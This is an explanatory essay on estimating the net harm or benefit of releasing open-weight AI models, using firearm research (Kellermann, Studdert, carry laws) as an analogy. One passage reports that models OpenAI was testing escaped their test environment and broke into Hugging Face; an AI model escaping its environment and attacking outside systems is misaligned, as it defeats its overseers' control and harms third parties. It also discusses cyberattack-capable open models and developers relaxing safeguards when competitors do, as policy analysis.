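# Estimating the Net Harm or Benefit of Releasing Dual-Use AI Capabilities, with Firearm Research as a Case Study

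## The question and the two disputes

A dual-use capability serves both harmful and protective ends. The usual example from computing is skill at finding software flaws, which helps intruders break in and owners make repairs. AI models that anyone can download now have this skill to a high degree, and companies, officials and researchers disagree about whether publishing such models makes the world more or less dangerous. Americans have had the same kind of argument for decades about guns, which help both robbers and the people they threaten. In both disputes, one side holds that wide access helps attackers more, the other holds that it helps defenders more, and each tends to talk as though it already knew whether the net effect was harmful or beneficial.

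An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets through training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favors open models, sets out the usual distinctions in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026): developers of fully open-source models also publish the training data and code, while closed models such as Claude and GPT are available only through their developers' services. A company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, refuse requests or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once the weights are released, so nobody can cut off access for attackers or defenders.

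Whether a release does more harm than good depends on what would have happened without it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a locksmith in a small town starts a course, open to anyone, on how common door locks fail. Over the next year, burglars who took the course use what they learned to break into twelve houses. They would have broken into nine of those anyway with a crowbar, so the course caused three burglaries. Other pupils replace their weak locks, and at four of their houses the new lock keeps out a burglar who would otherwise have got in. The net harm of the course is the number of burglaries it caused minus the number it prevented: 3 − 4 = −1. The town therefore had one fewer burglary than it would have had without the course.

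The counterfactual is the same town without the course, which nobody can observe. Police can count the twelve burglaries, but not the nine that would have happened anyway with a crowbar or the four that the course prevented. If the crowbar figure were seven instead of nine, the course would have caused five burglaries and the net effect would be 5 − 4 = +1, but the police records would be the same.

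An investigator can also compare totals instead of examining individual cases. Leaving aside burglaries that the course did not touch, the town had twelve with the course and would have had thirteen without it (the nine plus the four), so the difference is again −1. But nobody can observe the total without the course, so the investigator has to estimate it, perhaps from a neighboring town that had no locksmith. Firearm researchers have tried both methods.

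### The dispute over open-weight models

The argument about AI intensified in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. These were closed models, but the episode drew attention to open ones. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that many people saw it as a sign of worse attacks to come, especially once open models caught up with the frontier, which they trailed by three to six months. Open models had caught up before, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open and closed models in 2025 as advancing "in a tight loop". According to press reports, some American officials were also considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

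On July 24 twenty-five companies and organizations, with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among them, published an open letter against prohibition, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), put the number of signatory companies at 235 by August 2. OpenAI had joined them and Anthropic had not. (How a company makes its money helps to predict where it stands, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out.)

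The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they assume that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, and argue that defenders therefore need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Open models, they argue, give many teams that capability and let them find and fix flaws, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

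Defenders who need comparable capability could pay for a comparable closed model, so their need favors open weights only if closed models are sometimes unavailable to them. At least one case supports the signers on this point. Axios reported that Hugging Face used open models to analyze the attack on its own systems after commercial closed models had refused to do so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He agreed with much of it, including its points about competition and customers' control, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". His example was biology, where he feared that a sufficiently capable model might let someone make a weapon quickly,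 while defense against it would take years even in the best case. If the slow part of a defense is making and distributing a vaccine, a million more defenders with the same model may not shorten it by much.

Amodei also rejected a ban. Forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, he argued, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he wanted the question of whether open models add risk to "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". (He also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and for action against the large-scale copying of American models, but these answer a different worry, that authoritarian states will take the lead in AI.)

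Scott Alexander, a blogger who says he is neutral on open weights, found this position ambiguous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, but that Amodei had praised only the harmless ones and left readers to draw their own conclusion about the rest. The complaint seems fair, because a testing requirement has no effect on risk until someone decides what to do about a bad result.

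Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for wide access on broader grounds, first in a Wall Street Journal op-ed and then at length in Meta's August 10 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) covered the op-ed on July 28. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and explains it with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superhuman AI for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, every system would become more secure than it is today because the same AI would help to harden it.

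The actual choice lies somewhere between these two extremes, since closed models already reach a great many people. "Everyone" also includes attackers. The good outcome requires defenders to repair their systems faster than attackers exploit them, which the thought experiment assumes but does not show. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg argues that defenders will have more computing power, and so will get more intelligence out of the same models, and that they will sometimes have better models too. He also proposes that developers give the government early versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems. Both points are arguments for a balance that favors defenders, which is different from equal access.

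Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology. He sees few precedents for judging the risk, would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. With open weights, such a change can affect only later releases.

David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, compared the op-ed's argument to the claim that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In *Balance of terror*, published by Open Forum, he wrote that Zuckerberg and like-minded executives were roughly proposing to give "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hope that the good ones would outshoot the bad. Cold War strategists spent whole careers seeking a stable arrangement for two nuclear powers, and Wroe saw no reason to expect that billions of players would easily reach one. Even if they did, a period of carnage might come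 first. He thought it telling that Zuckerberg had treated biological threats separately. He granted that AI, unlike a gun, is not just a weapon and may do enormous good. He wanted elected governments to regulate it instead.

People on the other side of the dispute also compare AI to guns. Alexander quotes defenders of open models as arguing that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which adapts an old gun-rights slogan. But Wroe relies on the comparison too heavily. He treats the gun half as settled by "gun death statistics", and a count of gun deaths is like the count of twelve burglaries in the locksmith's town. It omits the deaths that would have happened without guns and whatever guns prevented.

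In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI gave the AI dispute a concrete case by releasing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong cyberattack abilities. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. They added that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities, but did not estimate the net effect.

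Lambert argued in early autumn that the people who warned about such models had made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, and that more than a month after the release there was little public sign of it. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), posted on October 30, he largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. Neither the quiet month nor the later incidents can settle the question alone. Closed models were also finding flaws over the same period, so the answer depends on how many of October's incidents would have happened if Zhipu had not released GLM-5.3.

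### The dispute over guns

People who hold that guns prevent crime cite two mechanisms. One is defensive gun use, which means showing or firing a gun to protect oneself, another person or property. The other is deterrence, since an offender who cannot tell which victims have guns may leave all of them alone. Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association gave the popular version of this view a week after the Sandy Hook school shooting, when he told reporters that only "a good guy with a gun" stops a bad one. He asked Congress that day for an armed police officer in every school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *National Rifle Association press conference transcript* (2012), but people have since used the slogan to support arming citizens as well. *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, by the economists Lott and Mustard (1997), makes the academic case that letting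 citizens carry concealed weapons deters violent crime. Opponents hold that guns add deaths, because a quarrel, robbery or suicidal crisis that a person might have survived turns fatal when a gun is at hand. Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for gun control, accuses the gun lobby of "baldly claiming that defensive gun use is common". Guns can both encourage and deter crime. *Firearms and Violence* (2005), a review by a National Research Council committee of scholars, observes that having a gun may make an offender readier to attempt a robbery, while knowing that the victim has one may put the offender off. It is even possible that gun robberies kill more people but injure fewer.

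There are three main kinds of evidence. Surveys ask people whether they have used a gun to defend themselves, in order to estimate the harm that guns prevent. Comparisons of owners with non-owners are used to estimate the harm that guns cause. Researchers match victims of homicide or suicide with similar people who were not victims and check which group had more guns, or they compare death rates between areas with many guns and areas with few. Researchers also study laws to try to estimate the net effect directly. They track crime rates in states that adopted a right-to-carry law, which requires officials to give a concealed-carry permit to any applicant who meets fixed conditions, and compare them with the rates expected without the law. The National Research Council called it "an empirical question" whether defensive gun use and concealed-carry laws bring society a net benefit or a net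 cost. RAND (2026), a policy research organization, finished a ten-year review of American gun policy in January 2026, covering 207 studies of 18 types of policy. Its co-director Rosanna Smart said that many areas still lacked rigorous research.

### The steps of an estimate

To turn claims like these into a number, a researcher first has to choose what to compare the release with. The world with a new open-weight model can be compared with one that has no such model, one where the same ability is available only through a company's service, or one where somebody else releases an equal model four months later. Each comparison gives a different answer, and people who talk past one another about open models have often just chosen different ones. The researcher then counts the harm, works out how much of it to attribute to the tool, and counts the protective uses, many of which leave no record.

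The other approach, which uses totals, has been tested longest in studies of concealed-carry laws. Whether it can work for AI depends on how closely releasing a model resembles changing a law. A state's carry law applies only within that state, so researchers can compare it with other states, but a downloadable model reaches every country on the same day. When there is no historical comparison, developers and outside testers can run experiments before release to measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Those experiments don't establish what attackers would use instead, how long a restriction would delay them, or whether it would hold back the dangerous ones or mainly everyone else.

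Competent researchers would make different choices at each of these points, so they need to report results in a way that shows how much the answer depends on each choice. Knowing who paid for the work and who controls the data also helps, since in both disputes either may be someone with a stake in the answer. Researchers then have to add up the harms and benefits. Rare disasters make this much harder, because a long record without one is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in fifty years and kill a very large number of people. The evidence may support different conclusions for different capabilities, so Amodei could be right about biology and Zuckerberg about software.

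## Choosing what to compare a release with

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. To state one, a researcher has to name the change, the alternative to compare it with, the outcome to count, the people concerned and the period. The question "Do guns make people safer?" leaves all five open. A researcher could specify them by asking instead, "How many more or fewer robberies did Texas have in the five years after its right-to-carry law took effect than it would have had under the old law?", though that question may still be very hard to answer.

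### Different questions about guns

Research on "more guns" covers at least four different changes: somebody buys a gun, an owner starts to carry one, a state relaxes its carry law, or the national stock grows. These are only loosely connected. A right-to-carry law doesn't give anyone a gun, and it may increase the number of guns carried in public by much less than the number of permits, because some permit holders were already carrying illegally and others will mostly leave their guns at home. One household's purchase has almost no effect on how easily robbers can get guns, but ten million purchases might have a noticeable effect.

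Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. More than half of American gun deaths are suicides, which a study of robbery leaves out. A gun kept at home can make a suicidal crisis fatal whether or not its owner may carry it in public, so a carry law might have little effect on suicide even if owning a gun has a large one. The National Research Council thought gun robberies might kill more people but injure fewer, in which case whether guns make robbery worse or better would depend on whether a researcher counts deaths or injuries.

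So it could be true both that a gun at home raises its owner's risk of suicide and that carry laws deter robbers. Yet people in the gun dispute often use either claim to rebut the other. People who apply LaPierre's slogan to armed citizens instead of school police change the subject in a similar way, since armed citizens may well have quite different effects from school police.

Researchers also have to say whose risk they are measuring. A hypothetical street of a hundred houses has twenty burglaries a year before half the households get guns. If burglars cannot tell which houses have guns and burglaries fall by half, the remaining ten are split evenly between owners and non-owners. Comparing the two groups shows no benefit from guns, although guns prevented ten burglaries. If burglars can tell, and break into only the houses without guns, the non-owners suffer all twenty burglaries. The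 comparison then shows a large benefit, although the street has as many burglaries as before. In both cases the comparison correctly measures the owners' advantage over their neighbors, but not the effect of guns on the whole street.

### The marginal-risk method

The debate about open models was similarly confused in early 2024. Some researchers had shown that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and others replied that the same information was on the internet. Both groups were right, but they disagreed about the danger because they were comparing the model with different things. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. Its six-step method is adapted from how computer-security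 specialists analyze threats. The paper applies the method to two kinds of misuse, finding flaws in software and making sexual images of people without their consent.

An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, because a lone hacker and a state agency will use a model differently. Second, the analyst describes the risk that exists without open models. Long before such models, attackers had automated tools for finding software flaws, and people used Photoshop to fake sexual images. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Third, the analyst lists existing defenses. Companies protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws, and a nonprofit coordinates the removal of known sexual images across online platforms.

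The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, since a company cannot easily tell whether someone looking for flaws is an attacker or the software's owner. The evidence was much stronger for sexual images, which had already harmed people in several real cases. Users could fine-tune an open model (train it further) to depict a particular person, and other people then needed little skill to use it. Developers of closed models could at least enforce limits.

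In the fifth step, the analyst estimates how easily new defenses could deal with the added risk. Language models could help defenders search their own code for flaws. But nobody could withdraw image models that already ran on phones and laptops, so defenders could only act against the distribution of specially trained versions and of the images themselves. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. For software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

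They concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that those studies were not necessarily wrong, but were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on software has not lasted. It applied to the models of early 2024, such as Llama 2, which added little to the tools that attackers already had. GLM-5.3 adds a great deal, if Fasano and colleagues are right, and Amodei and Zuckerberg now disagree about the assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues listed at the end. Their view of biology is also out of date. They cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet. But *Toward a Threat Actor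 Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that by August 2025 OpenAI had concluded from tests of its own open model, gpt-oss, that the release could add new biological capabilities. The verdict on sexual images has held up better, because nobody can withdraw the models it was based on.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot decide whether to release a model. It cannot weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk, or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. The fifth step includes defensive uses, but only as responses to the new attacks. If defenders also used the model to repair thousands of old flaws that criminals had been exploiting for years without AI, most of that work would not count, though it belongs in any estimate of the net effect.

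### Four baselines for one release

Under this method, the analyst also has to choose a baseline, which is the world to compare the release with. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at finding software flaws, and hospitals suffer 110 successful break-ins over the following year. That total reflects how both attackers and defenders used the model. The table gives invented totals for four worlds in which the developer does not publish it.

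| What happens instead | Break-ins that year | Net effect of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a model this capable | 122 | 110 − 122 = −12 |
| The developer offers the same model only through its own service | 90 | 110 − 90 = +20 |
| A rival's equal open model is already available | 109 | 110 − 109 = +1 |
| A rival publishes an equal open model four months later | 114 | 110 − 114 = −4 |

Compared with a world that has no such model, the release prevents twelve break-ins, because hospitals repair more flaws than attackers manage to exploit. Compared with the closed version it causes twenty, because hospitals could have used that version too and the developer would have shut out many of the attackers. If a rival's model is already available, the release hardly matters. If a rival would have published four months later, the release brings the benefit forward by a third of a year, and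 a third of twelve is four. (This assumes a steady rate of break-ins and an immediate effect.)

The best baseline depends on the decision. A developer choosing between a download and a paid service should use the +20. A legislature deciding whether anyone may publish such models cannot assume the rival's release will happen anyway, because its law might prevent that release too. To estimate AI's overall effect on cybercrime, a researcher can use a baseline with no AI at all. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes this approach, comparing a world where attackers make no significant use of AI with one where all of them use it fully. The difference between those worlds does not measure the effect of any single release.

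Developers often have more choices than publishing or withholding a model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and Zhipu (also called Z.AI), Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the question is often which release channel to use. Their example is GLM-5.3. By their account, Zhipu first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its service, and published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. If so, a world with only a restricted GLM-5.3 existed until the weights were published.

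The closed version is not always safer. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the safeguards on closed services also fail, and Hugging Face's experience in July shows that such services can turn defenders away. If the service in the table had refused most hospitals and let in most attackers, there might have been 130 break-ins instead of 90, and publishing the weights would have seemed to reduce the number.

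Comparing a release with a rival's model raises a different difficulty, because the release is harmless only if attackers would otherwise use the rival's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine the similar case of a developer that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has weak ones. They argue that the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because attackers may do more harm by combining models with different strengths. This is why, in the table, a second open model still adds one break-in.

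### How small steps add up

Comparing each release with what is already available can hide a large total increase in risk if every developer does it. Suppose ten open models come out one after another, and each raises the risk of some harm by 5% over the level left by the previous one. After ten releases, the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times what it was at the start, yet each developer can truthfully report an increase of 5%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers can reduce the marginal risk of each step by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. If they split every release into two equal steps, each would add just under 2.5%, but the total increase would still be 63%.

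Open weights make this worse. When a company withdraws a closed model, the level of risk can fall again, but an open model stays in circulation and becomes a permanent part of the baseline for the next one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open release by the developer's previous open release, calling this "a slippery slope". Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed models, and much lighter measures for those well below them. But as closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous abilities could move from heavy scrutiny to light, even if nobody had become better at defending against it. Zhipu has an obvious interest here as a developer of open models, but the framework warns that small increases compound and asks developers to review the cumulative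 trend periodically.

The alternative is to measure every model against the technology of a fixed date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that mature safety-critical industries mostly judge a system against a stable baseline, whereas AI developers use a variety of baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* likewise finds developers inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with the technology of about 2023 or with the riskiest models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, uses the term "risk creep" for the accumulation of small increases in risk in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). But it also sees drawbacks in a fixed standard, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI and the standard could handicap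 a careful developer whose competitors ignore it.

Better defenses could keep risk from accumulating. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls for companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk before they measure any steps, but it also notes that marginal risk could stay low if defenses improve along with models. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each of the ten releases, the total would end slightly below where it began. The 63% increase therefore assumes that defenses do not improve, and that assumption may be wrong to very different degrees for hacking and biology.

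Developers can reply that each of them controls only its own release. If nine others are going to publish anyway, the tenth can only hold the total increase to 55% instead of 63% by abstaining. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, follows this reasoning. By Anthropic's account, the previous version committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. But Williams and colleagues point out that this commitment had included an exception since October 2024, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In the current version, Anthropic goes further and argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates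 what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Other companies had already written related clauses into their safety policies, which Williams and colleagues compared in October 2025. OpenAI's policy allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announced it, and that OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's policy allowed weaker security for a model if its abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Meta reserved its highest risk rating for a model only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. Read literally, this rule could exclude two equally dangerous models from the rating, because the scenario could occur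 with either one alone.

A comment under the LessWrong post gives an extreme example. Three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and whoever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%. Each of the three can truthfully say that dropping out would lower the risk by less than three percentage points, and their marginal contributions add up to less than nine of the 89 points. Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

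The developers' reply is correct about what one company can cause, but it cannot show that the resulting total risk is acceptable. It also treats other companies' behavior as fixed, although a company that relaxes its safeguards gives its competitors the same excuse. Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve any decision to go ahead in which a marginal-risk argument plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if the company is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February version that introduced the change, says that honesty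 about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Stating the question

The people making an estimate should write down exactly what they want to know before anyone runs a test or collects data. Zhang recommends this for attackers in particular, because evaluations often leave the attacker undefined. Zhang proposes specifying attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time in advance, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The table below outlines these details and the other parts of the question for an invented release.

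| Part of the question | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Change | On March 1, 2027, a developer publishes the weights of a model skilled at finding software flaws |
| Alternative | The developer offers the same model only through its service, with identity checks for security work |
| What rivals do | One rival publishes an equal open model on September 1, whatever the developer decides |
| Outcome | Break-ins that shut down a hospital's computers for at least a day |
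| Attackers | Criminal groups of up to ten people with ordinary hacking skills, $50,000, six months to prepare and no state support |
| People affected | All American hospitals and their patients, whether or not the hospital uses the model |
| Period | The twelve months from March 1, 2027 |
| Fixed reference | The same outcome in a world with only the AI models available at the end of 2023 |

The question is how many more or fewer such shutdowns American hospitals will suffer in those twelve months if the developer publishes the weights than if it keeps the model behind its service. This difference accounts for both the shutdowns that the release causes and those it prevents. Including every hospital avoids the error in the street example, where guns looked protective because burglars had moved next door. The developer should also estimate how far the risk has moved since 2023, the fixed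 reference, and report the two estimates together so that a small change from this release does not hide a large total change. If the developer is wrong about the rival and no equal model appears in September, the release will affect the number of shutdowns for the whole year instead of mainly for the first six months.

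## Counting harm and attributing it to guns or models

American researchers can count almost all gun deaths, because a gunshot wound is hard to mistake and an official has to certify every death. In 2024, 44,447 people in the United States died of gun injuries, according to Pew Research Center (2026). HealthDay's *U.S. Gun Suicides Hit Record High, Even As Firearm Deaths Decline Overall* (2026) divides the total into 27,593 suicides (62%), 15,364 homicides (35%) and a small remainder, mostly accidents and shootings by police.

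These totals don't measure how many people died because guns were available. Some of the 44,447 would have died that year anyway, by another suicide method or in a knife attack. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, a higher share than for any other method, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. Guns therefore probably make many attempts fatal that people would otherwise have survived, but researchers can't tell how many from death certificates.

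### Guns at home and homicide

A case-control study can supply the missing comparison by matching victims with similar people who are still alive. *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home* (Kellermann, Rivara and colleagues, 1993) did this for three metropolitan counties in Ohio, Tennessee and Washington. Of 1,860 homicides there, 444 took place in the victim's home. The researchers interviewed a proxy for nearly every victim in this group, usually someone close to them. They then matched victims with people of the same sex, race and age range from the same neighborhood, which gave them 388 pairs.

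The victims' households more often included someone who used illegal drugs, had been arrested or had been hurt in a fight at home. After adjusting for such differences, Kellermann and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.7 for keeping a gun, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.4. An odds ratio divides the odds that a victim's home had a gun by the odds that a control's home had one. In an invented example where 50% of victims and 27% of controls had guns at home, the odds would be 50:50 and 27:73, and the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 2.7. Because homicide at home is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk in homes with guns divided by the risk in homes without them. Virtually all of the added risk was of being killed by a relative or intimate acquaintance.

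The result became famous in a distorted form. A blog post, *understanding case control studies of gun ownership as a risk factor* (2013), quotes the Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, as saying that people with guns at home are "almost 3 times more likely to be murdered". But about three quarters of the homicides happened outside the home. If a gun at home made no difference to those, an owner's total risk of murder would be roughly 0.24 × 2.7 + 0.76 ≈ 1.4 times a non-owner's.

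There are also reasons to doubt that guns caused the difference Kellermann and colleagues measured. Someone who has been threatened may buy a gun for protection and still be killed by the person who threatened them. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the danger led to the gun purchase. Confounding is a related problem, in which something else, such as dealing drugs, leads to both gun ownership and violent death. Statistical adjustment can correct for confounding only if the researchers have measured the factors that cause it.

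Misreported ownership could distort the result too. Many controls answered for themselves, and the gun owners among them may have denied having a gun, which a dead person's relative has less reason to do. In the invented example, if eight of every hundred controls had falsely denied owning a gun, the true share would be 35% and the odds ratio would fall from 2.7 to about 1.9.

Kleck and Hogan doubted the study's conclusion and set out in 1999 to produce a better estimate. Kellermann replied to critics by citing a 1997 study by Cummings and colleagues, which linked the legal purchase of a handgun to a long-lasting increase in the risk of violent death. A purchase is easier to verify than someone's memory of a gun, but frightened people also buy guns, so the link may partly reflect danger they already faced. Most of the killers were relatives or intimates, which counts against the explanation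 that drug dealers were arming themselves against rivals but doesn't rule out that people were arming themselves against a violent partner.

### Following handgun buyers

In a cohort study, researchers start with living people, record who gets a gun, and track who dies. This is possible in California because nearly all legal gun transfers there go through a dealer, who reports them to the state. Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California*, linked those reports to voter rolls and death records. For up to twelve years, they followed 26.3 million adults who had no earlier handgun purchase on record, 676,425 of whom acquired one during that time. The table gives their hazard ratios, which compare death rates between owners and non-owners of similar age and background in the same neighborhood.

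| Handgun owners compared with non-owners | Suicide by gun | Suicide by other methods | Suicide by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7.82 | 0.64 | 3.34 |
| Women | 35.15 | 1.01 | 7.16 |
| Everyone | 9.08 | 0.68 | 3.67 |

The last column is the best guide to attribution because it accounts for people who would otherwise have used another method. In the study, 1,354 handgun owners died by suicide, 1,200 of them with a gun. If the whole association were causal, about 369 suicides (1,354 ÷ 3.67) would have happened without the handguns. The handguns would then account for about 985 deaths instead of 1,200.

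State records largely solve the problem of misreporting. Some people counted as non-owners must have had illegal guns or guns bought before the records began in 1985, but this would make the difference between owners and non-owners look smaller than it is.

The records also date each purchase, which helps to check for reverse causation, since some people buy a gun in order to kill themselves. California imposes a ten-day wait, and from the 11th to the 30th day after purchase, owners' rate of gun suicide was about 100 times that of non-owners. That period accounted for 14% of all the owners' gun suicides. However, 52% came more than a year after purchase, when a plan to die at the time of purchase is a much less likely explanation. The hazard ratio for gun suicide was still 5.35 in the second and third years, then 1.58 in the next three and 2.61 after that. Owning a gun thus seems to carry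 a lasting risk, though a much smaller one than the overall ratio of nine suggests. The early deaths may also count as harm from guns, since some people who bought a gun in a crisis might have survived if they had been unable to get one.

Confounding is harder to exclude, because the researchers had no data on mental illness. Smoking, heavy drinking and injecting drugs are all associated with suicide, so as an indirect test the researchers checked whether gun owners died more often of the diseases these habits cause. Owners had lower death rates from lung cancer and alcoholic liver disease. Their death rate from endocarditis, a heart infection common among people who inject drugs, was higher, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Studdert and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured trait could explain the whole association only if it made suicide about six times as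 likely and were about six times as common among owners. National surveys had found similar rates of depression and suicide attempts in people with and without guns.

The same data contain an obvious case of confounding. Handgun owners' death rate from all causes was 20% lower than non-owners', though handguns don't prevent diseases such as cancer. The researchers think this is because people who can afford a handgun and travel to a dealer tend to be richer and healthier.

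*Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022), also led by Studdert, followed 17.6 million adults who did not own handguns. Almost 600,000 of them began living with an owner, either because someone in the household bought a handgun or because they moved in together (Stanford Law School, *Californians Living With Handgun Owners More Than Twice As Likely To Die*). They died by homicide at 2.33 times the rate of people who lived with non-owners (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 3.05). A spouse or partner was about seven times as likely to shoot them dead at home, and 84% of the victims of such shootings were women.

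These people had not bought the guns, so their own fears could not have led them to do so. But a household under threat may still arm itself, and men who are violent toward their partners may be more likely to buy handguns in the first place. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of home may have differed in ways they could not observe. Homicide was also rare, with 2,293 cases in the whole cohort, or about 13 per 100,000 people over the entire period, so a doubled risk was still small for any one person. (The study left out children, as the Los Angeles Times' *California adults who live with a gun owner face twice the risk* (2022) noted.)

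For the adults it covers, the ratio of 2.33 already accounts for lives the handgun saved, because each prevented killing lowers the homicide rate of people who live with owners. It omits any effect on neighbors. The evidence that guns at home add deaths is stronger for suicide than for homicide, because the suicide study could test the main alternative explanations more thoroughly.

### Counting AI-made abuse images

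When someone dies of a gunshot wound, investigators know that the weapon was a gun, but a fraudulent email often contains no sign of whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Misuse is easiest to count when it produces an image.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and assesses child sexual abuse imagery, identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reported that this was 14% more than the year before. A month later, The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gave a much larger increase for the same year by counting reports, each of which may contain many images. The table adds the figures for videos and, by subtraction, for still images.

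| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 (implied by the 14% rise) | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images | about 7,030 | about 4,590 | −35% |

A campaigner could truthfully cite the 265-fold increase in videos, and a skeptic could cite the one-third fall in still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF then found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it gave for all of 2025. These figures do show growth, since 6,310 in six months is also well above the pace of 2024, but comparing with 2025 alone makes it look steeper.

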